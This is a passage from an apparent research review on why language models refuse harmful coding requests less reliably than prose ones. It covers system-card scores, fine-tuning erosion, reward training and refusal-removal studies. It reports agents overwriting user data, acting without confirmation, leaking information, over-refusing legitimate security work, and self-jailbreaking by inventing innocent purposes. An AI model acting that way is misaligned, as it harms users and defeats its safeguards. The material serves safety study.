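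That addendum has no chat scores for GPT-5.2-thinking, the closest general model, but OpenAI's main GPT-5.2 card has some. On illicit requests, GPT-5.2-thinking scored 0.953 and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.897, so the coding model gave roughly twice as many forbidden answers. The coding model also scored lower on harassment (0.822 against 0.859), sexual content (0.908 against 0.940) and extremism (0.989 against 1.000), but higher on personal data (1.000 against 0.966). Comparing scores from different cards is risky, because GPT-5.1-thinking scored 1.000 on personal data in one card and 0.931 in another, a bigger difference than any of these gaps. Still, this pair is weaker evidence than the GPT-5 pair that coding models keep all of their chat safety.

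The same addendum contains a more relevant test, because it concerns computer security. OpenAI trained both GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex to help generously with security education but to refuse practical help with attacks, such as writing malware or stealing passwords. It then measured how often each model followed this policy on examples outside the training data.

| Test data | GPT-5.1-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
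|---|---|---|---|
| From real use | 0.866 | 0.966 | 0.921 |
| Synthetic | 0.930 | 0.993 | 0.939 |

OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as slightly below GPT-5.2-thinking, but the gap looks larger when measured by failure rates. GPT-5.2-Codex broke the policy in 7.9% of the examples from real use, compared with 3.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and in 6.1% of the synthetic examples, compared with 0.7%. A single compliance rate does not show how many of these failures gave an attacker useful help. The card also does not report results separately for code and explanations, so the gap could come from either.

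This result is the strongest sign in OpenAI's cards that specialising in code can reduce safety where it matters most for a coding model, but it comes from only one pair of models. The coding model still did better than GPT-5.1-thinking, a general model from the previous generation, so the difference between generations mattered at least as much as the difference between coding and general models.

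GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, fits the same pattern. OpenAI reported that the model complied with the security policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly less often than GPT-5.2-thinking, while giving more help with legitimate security work. This evaluation covered ordinary chat, multi-turn conversations and agentic tasks. On the general categories of harmful content, OpenAI found that the model matched or nearly matched GPT-5.2-thinking.

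The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 no longer allows a direct comparison between coding and general models, because GPT-5.6 is a family of general models that OpenAI offers in both ChatGPT and Codex, with no separate coding version. The card's table of harmful content doesn't include any earlier Codex model either. OpenAI ran these tests without its outer safeguards, so the scores measure the models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, scored 0.934 on violent illicit behaviour and 0.987 on non-violent illicit behaviour, compared with 0.975 and 0.993 for GPT-5.2-thinking. OpenAI judged the new family similar to its earlier reasoning models except on gore, where scores fell.

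### Uneven refusals on a biology test

Refusal rates in the Codex cards vary most on a biology test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The multiple-choice questions are meant to measure how much a model knows about practical laboratory problems that could hold up someone trying to make a biological weapon.

Some models declined to answer part of the test, or gave a "safe completion", a reply that helps as far as it can while leaving out dangerous details. OpenAI reported the combined rates to explain why one model seemed to have become worse at biology:

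| Model | Refusals and safe completions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 30% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.3% |

Specialising in code probably did not remove GPT-5.2's caution about biology, even though GPT-5.2-thinking refused 30% of the time on one test and GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version, refused 0.1%. On the other biology tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, every model refused less than 4% of the time, so the 30% is peculiar to that test. The rates for the coding models before and after GPT-5.2-Codex also show that a coding model's refusal rate need not fall to zero.

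A capability test is weak evidence of how a model handles harmful requests. Its questions usually don't involve a user who wants to hurt anyone. A student whose experiment has failed might need the same answer, and picking the right option from a list gives an attacker less help than a written plan would. Answering may therefore be the correct behaviour, in which case the model with the 30% refusal rate was making the mistakes. The test has no agreed list of questions that a safe model should decline, so nobody can tell which refusals were correct.

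OpenAI found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in a long-form set about obtaining sensitive information at each stage of making a biological weapon. GPT-5.1-Codex, a closely related model, refused 6% of the multiple-choice biology test. Coding models of that generation could clearly refuse biology questions, and whether they did depended on what the questions asked for.

Developers treat refusals as a nuisance in these tests because a model that refuses can look less capable than it is. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts each refusal as a correct answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing several versions from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the safeguards and training against harm. Anthropic based its assessment on the highest score any version achieved. Tests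 designed to work around refusals are poor evidence of how strong those refusals are.

### From conversation to action

Almost all of OpenAI's scores for harmful content come from conversations. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, published in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe the conversational tests reflected the real-world risk of a model built for coding. It repeated the point in the next two Codex cards. A coding agent can do damage through the commands it runs without writing anything prohibited.

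OpenAI's tests of destructive actions measure whether an agent leaves a user's changes intact while it works. GPT-5-Codex had refused every request in the malware golden set, but it scored only 0.66 on avoiding destructive actions. GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was trained with a simulated user in the same way as GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.75, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76. Training on harmful conversations had evidently not taught the models to take care with files. This is understandable, because a user who asks for a tidy folder has no harmful purpose for the model to recognise.

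The later general models also have difficulty here. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. When the test also required the agent to complete its task correctly, both models scored 0.44. OpenAI had previously relied partly on extra written instructions telling its models to be careful. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without those instructions, so the score reflects the model's behaviour more directly.

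Agents also encounter harmful instructions from people other than their users. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. To train codex-1 against these attacks, OpenAI reused its safety data from earlier models and added examples from coding environments. In a test for coding agents, codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex each ignored 98% of the attacks, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ignored all of them. As with malware, OpenAI did not publish the separate effects of the general safety data and the code-specific data.

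Another test measures whether a model asks the user to confirm important actions while operating a computer. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.99 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.91 for other actions, compared with 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94 for GPT-5.2-thinking.

OpenAI has since begun to estimate how its models will behave in real use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the final reply, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's content rules. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5. The conversations came only from ChatGPT, so the forecast does not cover harmful requests made in Codex.

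A similar simulation for GPT-6 Astra did use coding work, drawn from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks. OpenAI reported about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence about what an agent does unasked while working for OpenAI's staff, who presumably rarely ask it for malware. Neither simulation covers a malicious user working with a coding agent.

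### Claude in chat and in Claude Code

Anthropic's tests come closer to that situation because its coding agent, Claude Code, runs the same Claude models that people use for chat. If a model refuses harmful requests more reliably in chat than in Claude Code, the difference would have to come from the requests, the tools or the instructions given to the model, since there is no separate coding version with extra training.

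For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic evaluated harmful chat requests separately from malicious coding requests, malicious use of Claude Code and malicious computer use. The model refused legitimate requests less often than other recent Claude models, but when coding or operating a computer, it sometimes took risky steps without first asking the user. A low rate of over-refusal is good in a chat assistant, but it does not ensure that the model will ask for permission when it has tools.

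Refusals in Claude Code have not always matched those in chat. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that on security-related test cases in Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Such a large improvement implies that Sonnet 4.6 had complied with a fair number of malicious requests despite its general safety training from Anthropic.

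The rise in over-refusal makes the improvement harder to interpret. If Sonnet 5 had only become better at telling attackers from defenders, it would refuse more malicious requests without refusing more legitimate ones. It refuses more of both, which fits at least some increase in wariness of security work in general, though the model may also have become better at recognising harm.

Results have not improved steadily as models have become more capable, either. Claude Mythos 5 and its sibling Fable 5 performed about as well against malicious attacks on agents as two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. On the coding and computer use tests, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between those two earlier models. Anthropic says the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have stronger cyber abilities than any model it had released before, so each malicious request that gets through could do more harm.

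Some of the safety that users see in chat comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of every conversation, rather than from the model itself. Mythos 5 handled certain conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the system prompt of its chat site, claude.ai. That change does not reach products with different system prompts, and Anthropic was working to build the improvement into the training of future models. System prompts can also make a model less safe. Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to harmful system prompts, although its resistance to misuse improved overall. An agent's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which instructions the testers gave it.

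Carry-over may be weaker still when an agent works through a graphical interface, viewing the screen and clicking. After a pilot investigation with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in that setting. The finding does not measure refusals in code, but it shows the same general problem in a model that had no separate coding version. Safety that a developer has trained and tested mainly in conversation can weaken when the model's output is a series of actions.

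## Why refusals can be weaker for code

Four explanations could account for weaker refusals in code, and several may apply to the same model. Each leads to a prediction that researchers can test.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Prose-heavy safety data: the model learned to refuse mainly from conversations, and the habit does not fully extend to programs. | Adding safety examples in code narrows the gap between refusals of code and refusals of explanations. |
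| Unclear purpose: the same program can serve defence or attack, so a request reveals little about intent. | The gap narrows when both kinds of request state the harm equally openly. |
| Erosion: later training on harmless data wears away earlier safety training. | The model refuses less after coding training than before it, in prose as well as in code. |
| Reward for finishing: training that rewards completed tasks favours compliance. | Refusals fall further when training rewards completed tasks than when the model learns the same tasks by imitation. |

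Prose-heavy training data and unclear purpose could make refusals weaker for code than for prose, even in a model that never specialised in code. Erosion and reward weaken refusals over time, and they create this gap only if refusals weaken faster for code.

### Prose-heavy safety data

A model trained to refuse questions about drugs and explosives might learn to associate refusal with those subjects, with the wording of such questions, or with harm in general. Only an association with harm in general would carry over reliably to requests for malware.

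Safety examples can be a small part of a model's training, and those involving code can be an even smaller part. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight coding and agent model from the company Reflection. Reflection trained one version for safety and another for capability, then trained the released model to imitate both. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the worked examples for the safety version and 5% of its reinforcement learning tasks. Most of those safety tasks were single requests, but some involved agents using tools.

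Proportions like these make the explanation plausible, but a few well-chosen examples could still teach a model a general rule. Codex-1 refused to build a drug-selling website, which is one sign that training on chat data can affect how a model handles coding requests.

### Unclear purpose

A program that encrypts every file in a folder could be used to protect a laptop's data or to extort its owner, so a request for the code may not reveal a harmful purpose. By contrast, a question about how criminals use such programs usually mentions the crime. The RMCBench results fit this explanation, since models refused far more often when a request named the attack.

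Some models comply even with requests whose harmful purpose is plain, and unclear purpose cannot explain those cases. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared models before and after training on harmless reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 openly harmful requests, and the retrained models to between 60% and 95%.

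The retrained models' written reasoning often supplied an innocent purpose for the request. Given a request about stealing customers' card details, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the user had mentioned nothing like that. Such reasoning preceded between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. When Yong and Bach asked the retrained models to classify the requests, the models still labelled 95–99% unsafe.

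These models could still recognise harm but had lost much of their tendency to refuse. A truly ambiguous coding request would presumably be even easier to read as innocent, but the study did not test this.

### Erosion by harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that fine-tuning can erode refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They posed 330 harmful requests in eleven categories and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. After training on one collection, the share of answers scored 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A second collection caused smaller increases.

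Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most weakened. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models' safety data might have covered these subjects less well, or that the pretraining text might be the cause. If thin coverage was the cause, prose-heavy safety data and erosion would compound each other, because erosion would first remove the refusals with the least support in the data.

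Both models are now old, and neither study condition involved specialising in code. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) later looked more closely at how far such results depend on chance. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two instruction collections of 14,624 examples each, neither containing safety questions. They made five passes through each collection, saving the model after each pass, and repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. These runs produced 100 saved models, and a control experiment brought the total to 150.

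The team tested the models on 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share each model fulfilled. This share rose substantially after the extra training for both models on both collections. However, results could differ widely between runs that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Even a single saved model gave different results when the team tested it five times, and the spread was generally wider after the extra training. Comparing one run before training with one run after it can therefore reveal a large fall in refusals, but it is poor evidence of a change of a few percentage points.

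For the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the training questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. Harmful compliance rose much less, and with one collection of questions it fell slightly after the first pass. The increase therefore seems to come mainly from unfamiliar content or formatting, rather than from training itself. Coding data written by people or other models would often be unfamiliar in both ways.

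The paper describes both open models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the plain pretrained versions. If the team used those, some of the rise could come from the models simply learning to follow instructions. The team also trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, but that model became less harmful. They took this as a sign that OpenAI adds safeguards to the process.

### How a coding update can change refusals

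A language model uses the same parameters to answer coding tasks and harmful requests, so a change that helps with one can affect the other. When a model learns from worked examples, this happens in five steps:

1. The model receives a coding task with a good answer. The training program calculates the loss, L, which is lower when the model gives the answer's tokens a higher probability.
2. The program calculates the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way.
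3. The move also changes R, the log-probability that the model begins a refusal when it receives a particular harmful request. For a small step of size η, the change is roughly ΔR ≈ −η(∇R · ∇L).
4. If the two gradients point partly in the same direction, their product is positive and R falls. Harmless data contains no refusals, so no example directly pushes R back up.
5. After many such steps, a compliant opening can become more likely than a refusal, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening.

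A modest shift in scores can greatly change how often a model refuses when the scores for refusing and complying are close. Suppose the model chooses between only two openings, and the score for refusing is 2 units higher than the score for complying. It refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. If training lowers the difference by 3 units, to −1, the probability drops to about 27%.

One theory is that training erodes refusals through a few examples whose gradients conflict strongly with safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Training on 100 ordinary instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. Choosing the examples with the least conflict usually lowered that rate, but it stayed above 50%.

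The training was unusually harsh, and Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 68.64% to 55.01%, a loss few developers would accept. Limiting how far training could change the parameters kept harmful answers at 2.4% after 100 examples, though this protection weakened with more examples.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed causes of erosion. Safety may depend on a small share of the parameters, new training may pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, or similarity between the new data and the safety data may matter. These explanations are compatible with the five steps, since each is a reason why harmless training might change R so much.

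### The first words of an answer

Refusals may be easy to dislodge because safety training acts mostly on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pretrained models behind them. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

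D = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability the chat model gives token t, q(t) is the probability the pretrained model gives it, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero when the two models agree completely. D was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had changed the openings of answers far more than their continuations. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

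Much of the refusal behavior depended on stock opening phrases. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the pretrained model's answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The pretrained model had no safety training, but it had learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows a refusal.

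Qi and colleagues attribute refusals' dependence on the first few words of an answer to the examples that models learn from. People rarely write example answers that start to help and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one. Coding training then gives the model thousands of answers that start the task straight away, which pushes it away from the opening words that refusals depend on.

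Training on harmless examples also seems to override refusals without erasing the mechanism that produces them. Guo and colleagues decoded a model's internal state at each layer just before its first token, and subtracted the highest score for a compliant word from the highest score for a refusing one. In the safety-trained model, the difference became positive in the late layers, favoring refusal. After harmless training, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the retrained model restored 96.9% of the difference. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero.

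Developers can make safety training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 of an answer about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal recognition of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer continues.

### The same models before and after coding training

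Only a comparison of the same model before and after training can separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of model size and family. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for five models in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They trained each model on harmless coding-agent tasks and tested it on risky tasks from RedCode.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful tasks carried out before | Harmful tasks carried out after |
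|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.17% | 2.60% | 43.38% | 66.06% |
| GLM-4 9B | 13.70% | 1.48% | 63.29% | 72.39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.02% | 3.10% | 58.33% | 86.02% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.05% | 37.01% | 30.09% | 41.96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.86% | 3.15% | 50.23% | 77.82% |

Every model refused less and carried out more harmful tasks. Four of them also succeeded at more harmless tasks, so some of the extra harm could reflect greater skill. Skill is least likely to explain Llama's increase, because its success on harmless tasks stayed at 71.77%. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell by only three points, which could be chance, and OpenAI's service may have protected it here too.

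Training changed how the models' responses began, as the shallow-alignment finding would suggest. Before training, 86% of Llama's refusals on the RedCode tasks began with "I can't". In a parallel experiment with web-browsing agents, training made the agents much more likely to begin by carrying out the harmful task. Llama's refusal rate in that experiment fell from 31.75% to 7.94%, but the rates for GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 rose, even though both models completed more harmful tasks.

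Hahm and colleagues did not ask for prose explanations of the same harms, so their results cannot show whether refusals weakened faster for code. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) conclude that specialising in code weakens safety more than specialising in mathematics or medicine, but their evidence for this is weak. They used a different test for each subject, and the one for code counted security flaws rather than refusals. They also did not test the general model that the coding model was built from.

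### Rewards for finished tasks

Reinforcement learning on code rewards programs that pass their tests, and a refusal never passes one. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out what this kind of training should do in an idealised model:

p*(r) = p(r) e^(g(r)/β) / Z

Here p(r) is the probability that the model answers in way r before training, p*(r) is that probability after training, and g(r) is the chance that answering this way earns the reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

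Suppose a model refuses a coding task 20% of the time and attempts it 80% of the time, and half of its attempts succeed. With β at 0.5, refusals fall to about 8%. If no response to a malicious request earns a reward, every way of answering has the same g, so the formula leaves the refusal rate unchanged. This argument is weaker for a real network because the formula treats each request separately, while a network shares parameters across requests, so what it learns from one can affect how it responds to another.

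Cho and colleagues also compared models before and after training, using 1,418 harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lowered the average share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while training models to imitate worked reasoning raised it by about 25 points. In one model trained with rewards for correct code, the share of harmful answers on the largest set of prompts barely changed, from 14.3% to 14.9%.

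Some models did not follow the average, which includes pretrained models that had little safety training to lose. Some of those pretrained models improved considerably, but on the largest set, a 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model went from 9.9% harmful answers to 15.7% after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Yong and Bach found, less reassuringly, that models given only reinforcement learning after safety training also complied with harmful requests much more often than before. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges. Yong and Bach also set a low bar for harm, counting an answer as harmful if it scored 2 or higher on a scale where 1 was completely safe. These differences may explain the disagreement, but neither study can settle it.

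Training on agent tasks can cause problems even without a reward. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate harmless tool use raised its rate of leaking information in simulations from 4.6% to 15.5%. The model leaked without being asked to, so this is only indirect evidence about refusals.

Beam shows a milder effect in a released model. Reinforcement learning raised the safety version's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but lowered its help with harmless ones by 10.5%. When Reflection then combined the safety and capability versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and help with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The capability version was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so its tendency to complete tasks may have carried over. Combining the versions could also have corrected the safety version's over-refusal.

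### Which explanations have direct evidence

Erosion has the strongest support, because several teams have compared the same models before and after harmless training and observed that their refusals weakened. It cannot explain every weak refusal, though, because Code Llama's safety training came last and so could not have been weakened by its code training. Erosion also doesn't explain why a model would refuse harmful requests for explanations more reliably than harmful requests for programs, unless its code refusals were more fragile to begin with.

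There is direct evidence that models refuse less when a request doesn't state its purpose, but not that this explains the gap between code and prose. Safety training data that is mostly prose is a plausible cause, and it fits the weakness that Qi and colleagues found for malware in 2023, but what developers have published about their training data isn't enough to establish causation. The evidence on rewards is mixed, and most of it comes from general harmful questions rather than requests for malicious code.

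### A comparison that would separate them

A controlled experiment would have eight conditions, all starting from copies of one pretrained model. Half would receive safety training in prose only, and the other half would receive the same amount with some of the prose examples replaced by code. Within each half, one condition would then receive no further training, one would receive training on harmless prose, one would receive imitation training on harmless coding tasks, and one would receive reinforcement learning on the same coding tasks.

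Every model would then face matched requests for a program and an explanation, with the harmful purpose stated in some pairs and left out in others. Legitimate requests would reveal any over-refusal. With K and C again standing for the refusal rates on explanations and code, the gap is K − C, and the researchers could test each explanation separately:

- For prose-heavy data, they would compare the gap in copies with and without code in their safety training, before any later training.
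- For unclear purpose, they would compare the gap when requests state the harm with the gap when they do not.
- For erosion, they would look for falls in K and C after harmless training. A larger fall in C would show that code refusals are more fragile, and the copies trained on harmless prose would show whether coding data does more damage than other data.
- For rewards, they would compare reinforcement learning with imitation of the same tasks, after checking that both had improved coding skill by a similar amount.

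Each condition would need several runs because refusal rates vary between seeds. If the widest spread Fraser and colleagues found were typical, the standard deviation would be about 0.04. With five seeds per condition, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of 0.04 × √(2/5), or about 0.025. Forty training runs would therefore be enough to detect differences of more than about five percentage points, a threshold slightly above the smallest gap Young and Moody reported among their thirteen coding models.

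## What remains when refusals are removed

A model that no longer refuses one kind of harmful request could still recognise that the request is harmful, judge the act wrong, or refuse requests about other kinds of harm. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, but almost entirely in general chat models. Some researchers removed refusals and measured what else changed, while others tested how closely recognition, judgement and refusal are connected in ordinary models.

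### Recognition and refusal as separate signals

The simplest way to test whether a model recognises harm is to ask it. When asked, the models that Yong and Bach retrained still labelled nearly all harmful requests unsafe. This doesn't show whether a model also recognises the harm while it is answering the request.

To find out, researchers measure a model's internal activity. A language model represents each token it reads as a list of thousands of numbers, its internal state at that point, and every layer of the network updates the list. If the states for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones in a consistent way, researchers can treat the difference as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. They compare two directions, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

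cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular, in which case a state can move along one without moving along the other.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmfulness and refusal share a direction in a model's activations. Safety-trained models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, which makes the two hard to separate, so the researchers examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states for these cases grouped by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful request resembled a refused harmful one. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request, the states grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

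In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. That is low, but well above the 0.01 or so typical of two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for such models.

Their other test changed the internal states directly. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing the state for a harmless request along the harm direction tended to switch the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

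The second half of that result is weaker than the first. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong forum post about the work, a reader pointed out that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. The reply accepted that the refusal direction may mostly trigger words that express refusal. If so, it would make "No" more likely regardless of what the model had encoded about harm.

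Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test on newer models. Pushing states along the harm direction reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5 14B and 23% from Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result disappeared in a stricter version that compared the harm direction with a random one of the same strength. The evidence that the harm direction controls a model's answers about harm is therefore stronger for some models than for others.

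Zhao and colleagues also tested the case closest to the question here, models retrained to accept harmful requests, and found the harm signal largely unchanged. They used the same signal to build a detector of unsafe requests. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model made to detect unsafe content. A provider could add such a detector to a hosted model, but someone running an open-weight model could leave it out.

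### How general the separation is

The separation depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions of Llama 3.1 8B lie close together in the middle layers and become nearly perpendicular in the late ones. The overall structure recurred in five model families.

Chua and colleagues also measured the states while models were writing. The harm signal appeared during harmful answers even when the model had not represented the request as harmful. They derived this signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so some of it may reflect subject matter. Still, the finding implies that a model can produce a harmful answer while detecting the harm.

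They then trained models so that the two signals would rise together. Successful attempts to get round refusals became 4.67 times rarer in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 times rarer in Qwen2.5 7B. Such a large improvement suggests that recognising harm had not reliably led to refusal before. The researchers did not test whether the link would survive later changes to the model.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a multilingual model. Harm became detectable in the middle layers, in nearly the same form in every language. The harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages tested, and 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages. Refusal formed in later layers and in a different direction, so a model can detect harm evenly across languages but refuse unevenly. The same arrangement could explain why a model might recognise harm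 equally well in prose and code but refuse less often in code, though the paper compared only human languages. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also concludes that the harm and refusal signals are partially distinct, and found the harm signal easier to detect during long adversarial conversations.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) disputes one of the usual grounds for separating harm recognition from refusal. It reports that the low cosine similarity between its own harm and refusal directions came largely from over-refusals of harmless requests with alarming words. Once the test separated harm from wording, refusal mainly followed harm. This is a good reason to distrust a low cosine on its own, but there could still be two signals. Refusal could be a later step that depends on recognizing harm, in which case removing it would leave the recognition in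 place.

### What a probe can show

Much of this evidence relies on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label, such as "harmful", from a model's internal state. If a probe succeeds, the state contains information that correlates with the label. But the model may not use that information, and the information may not be about harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes classified at least 98% of new requests correctly when the requests came from the collections used in training, but detected only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

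The probes had instead learned how harmful requests in the training collections tend to be phrased. A basic classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data, usually scoring above 95%. The team then replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. When the team also rephrased them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

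They had also learned to react to alarming words, and raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing words such as "kill". One of these questions, about killing a Python process, is nearly the same as the one Code Llama wrongly refused.

These results affect some of the separation evidence more than the rest. Harmful requests that a model accepts are still phrased like harmful requests, so the grouping that Zhao and colleagues observed could partly reflect wording. It is harder to explain by wording the experiments in which changing the model's internal state changed its answer, since the wording stayed the same. Wang and colleagues showed that a probe can score almost perfectly without finding a general representation of harm, but not that models lack one.

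*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a refusal rate can fall for two reasons: the model may no longer detect the harm, or it may detect the harm but not act on it. Behaviour alone cannot show which. Developers would fix the first problem with more or better safety data, and the second by reconnecting detection to refusal. The researchers tried to distinguish the two with a probe, but withdrew the result because the probe did not meet their standard.

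The evidence that recognition survives is therefore strongest where internal measurements agree with what a model writes when asked. The written evidence is clear for the models that Yong and Bach retrained, but for models whose refusals were deliberately removed, the evidence comes mainly from internal signals.

### Moral judgement after refusal removal

Judging an act wrong takes more than detecting harm. Reblitz-Richardson tested this judgement by giving models 48 short scenarios with a fixed choice of verdicts, before and after removing their refusals. In OLMo-3 7B, a general model from Ai2, the refusal rate on a mix of borderline and harmful requests fell from 0.25 to 0.00, while the judgement score went from 0.75 to 0.73, or from 36 correct verdicts to 35.

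A comparison of three general models used a different set of requests, all of them harmful:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Judgement before | Judgement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.750 | 0.604 |

OLMo-3's judgement score rose slightly in this comparison, and Qwen2.5's fell by three scenarios. Random changes to the models produced differences of about the same size, so neither result is evidence that judgement changed.

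The test also cannot rule out a modest loss of harm-avoidance. If removing refusals changed the verdict on 10% of the 48 scenarios, in either direction, the standard error of the difference in scores would be about √(0.10/48), or 0.046. A drop of up to nine percentage points could then easily be due to chance. With 400 scenarios, the standard error would be about 0.016.

Llama 3.1 is a clear exception. It lost seven correct verdicts, and its score of 0.604 was not far above guessing if every scenario offered two choices. Equally large random changes to the model left its score at about 0.75, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop. A weaker version of the change that removed refusals had already lowered the judgement score by 0.083 while the refusal rate was still 0.90. Losing refusals cannot have caused the loss of judgement, because the loss of judgement came first. It looks more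 like a side effect of the change that removed refusals.

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that a probe for moral content was 100% accurate before and after removal in all three models. This adds little, because the same kind of probe was already 100% accurate throughout OLMo-3's training, and it stayed at 100% in Llama while the model's verdicts got worse.

### Why condemning an act does not prevent helping with it

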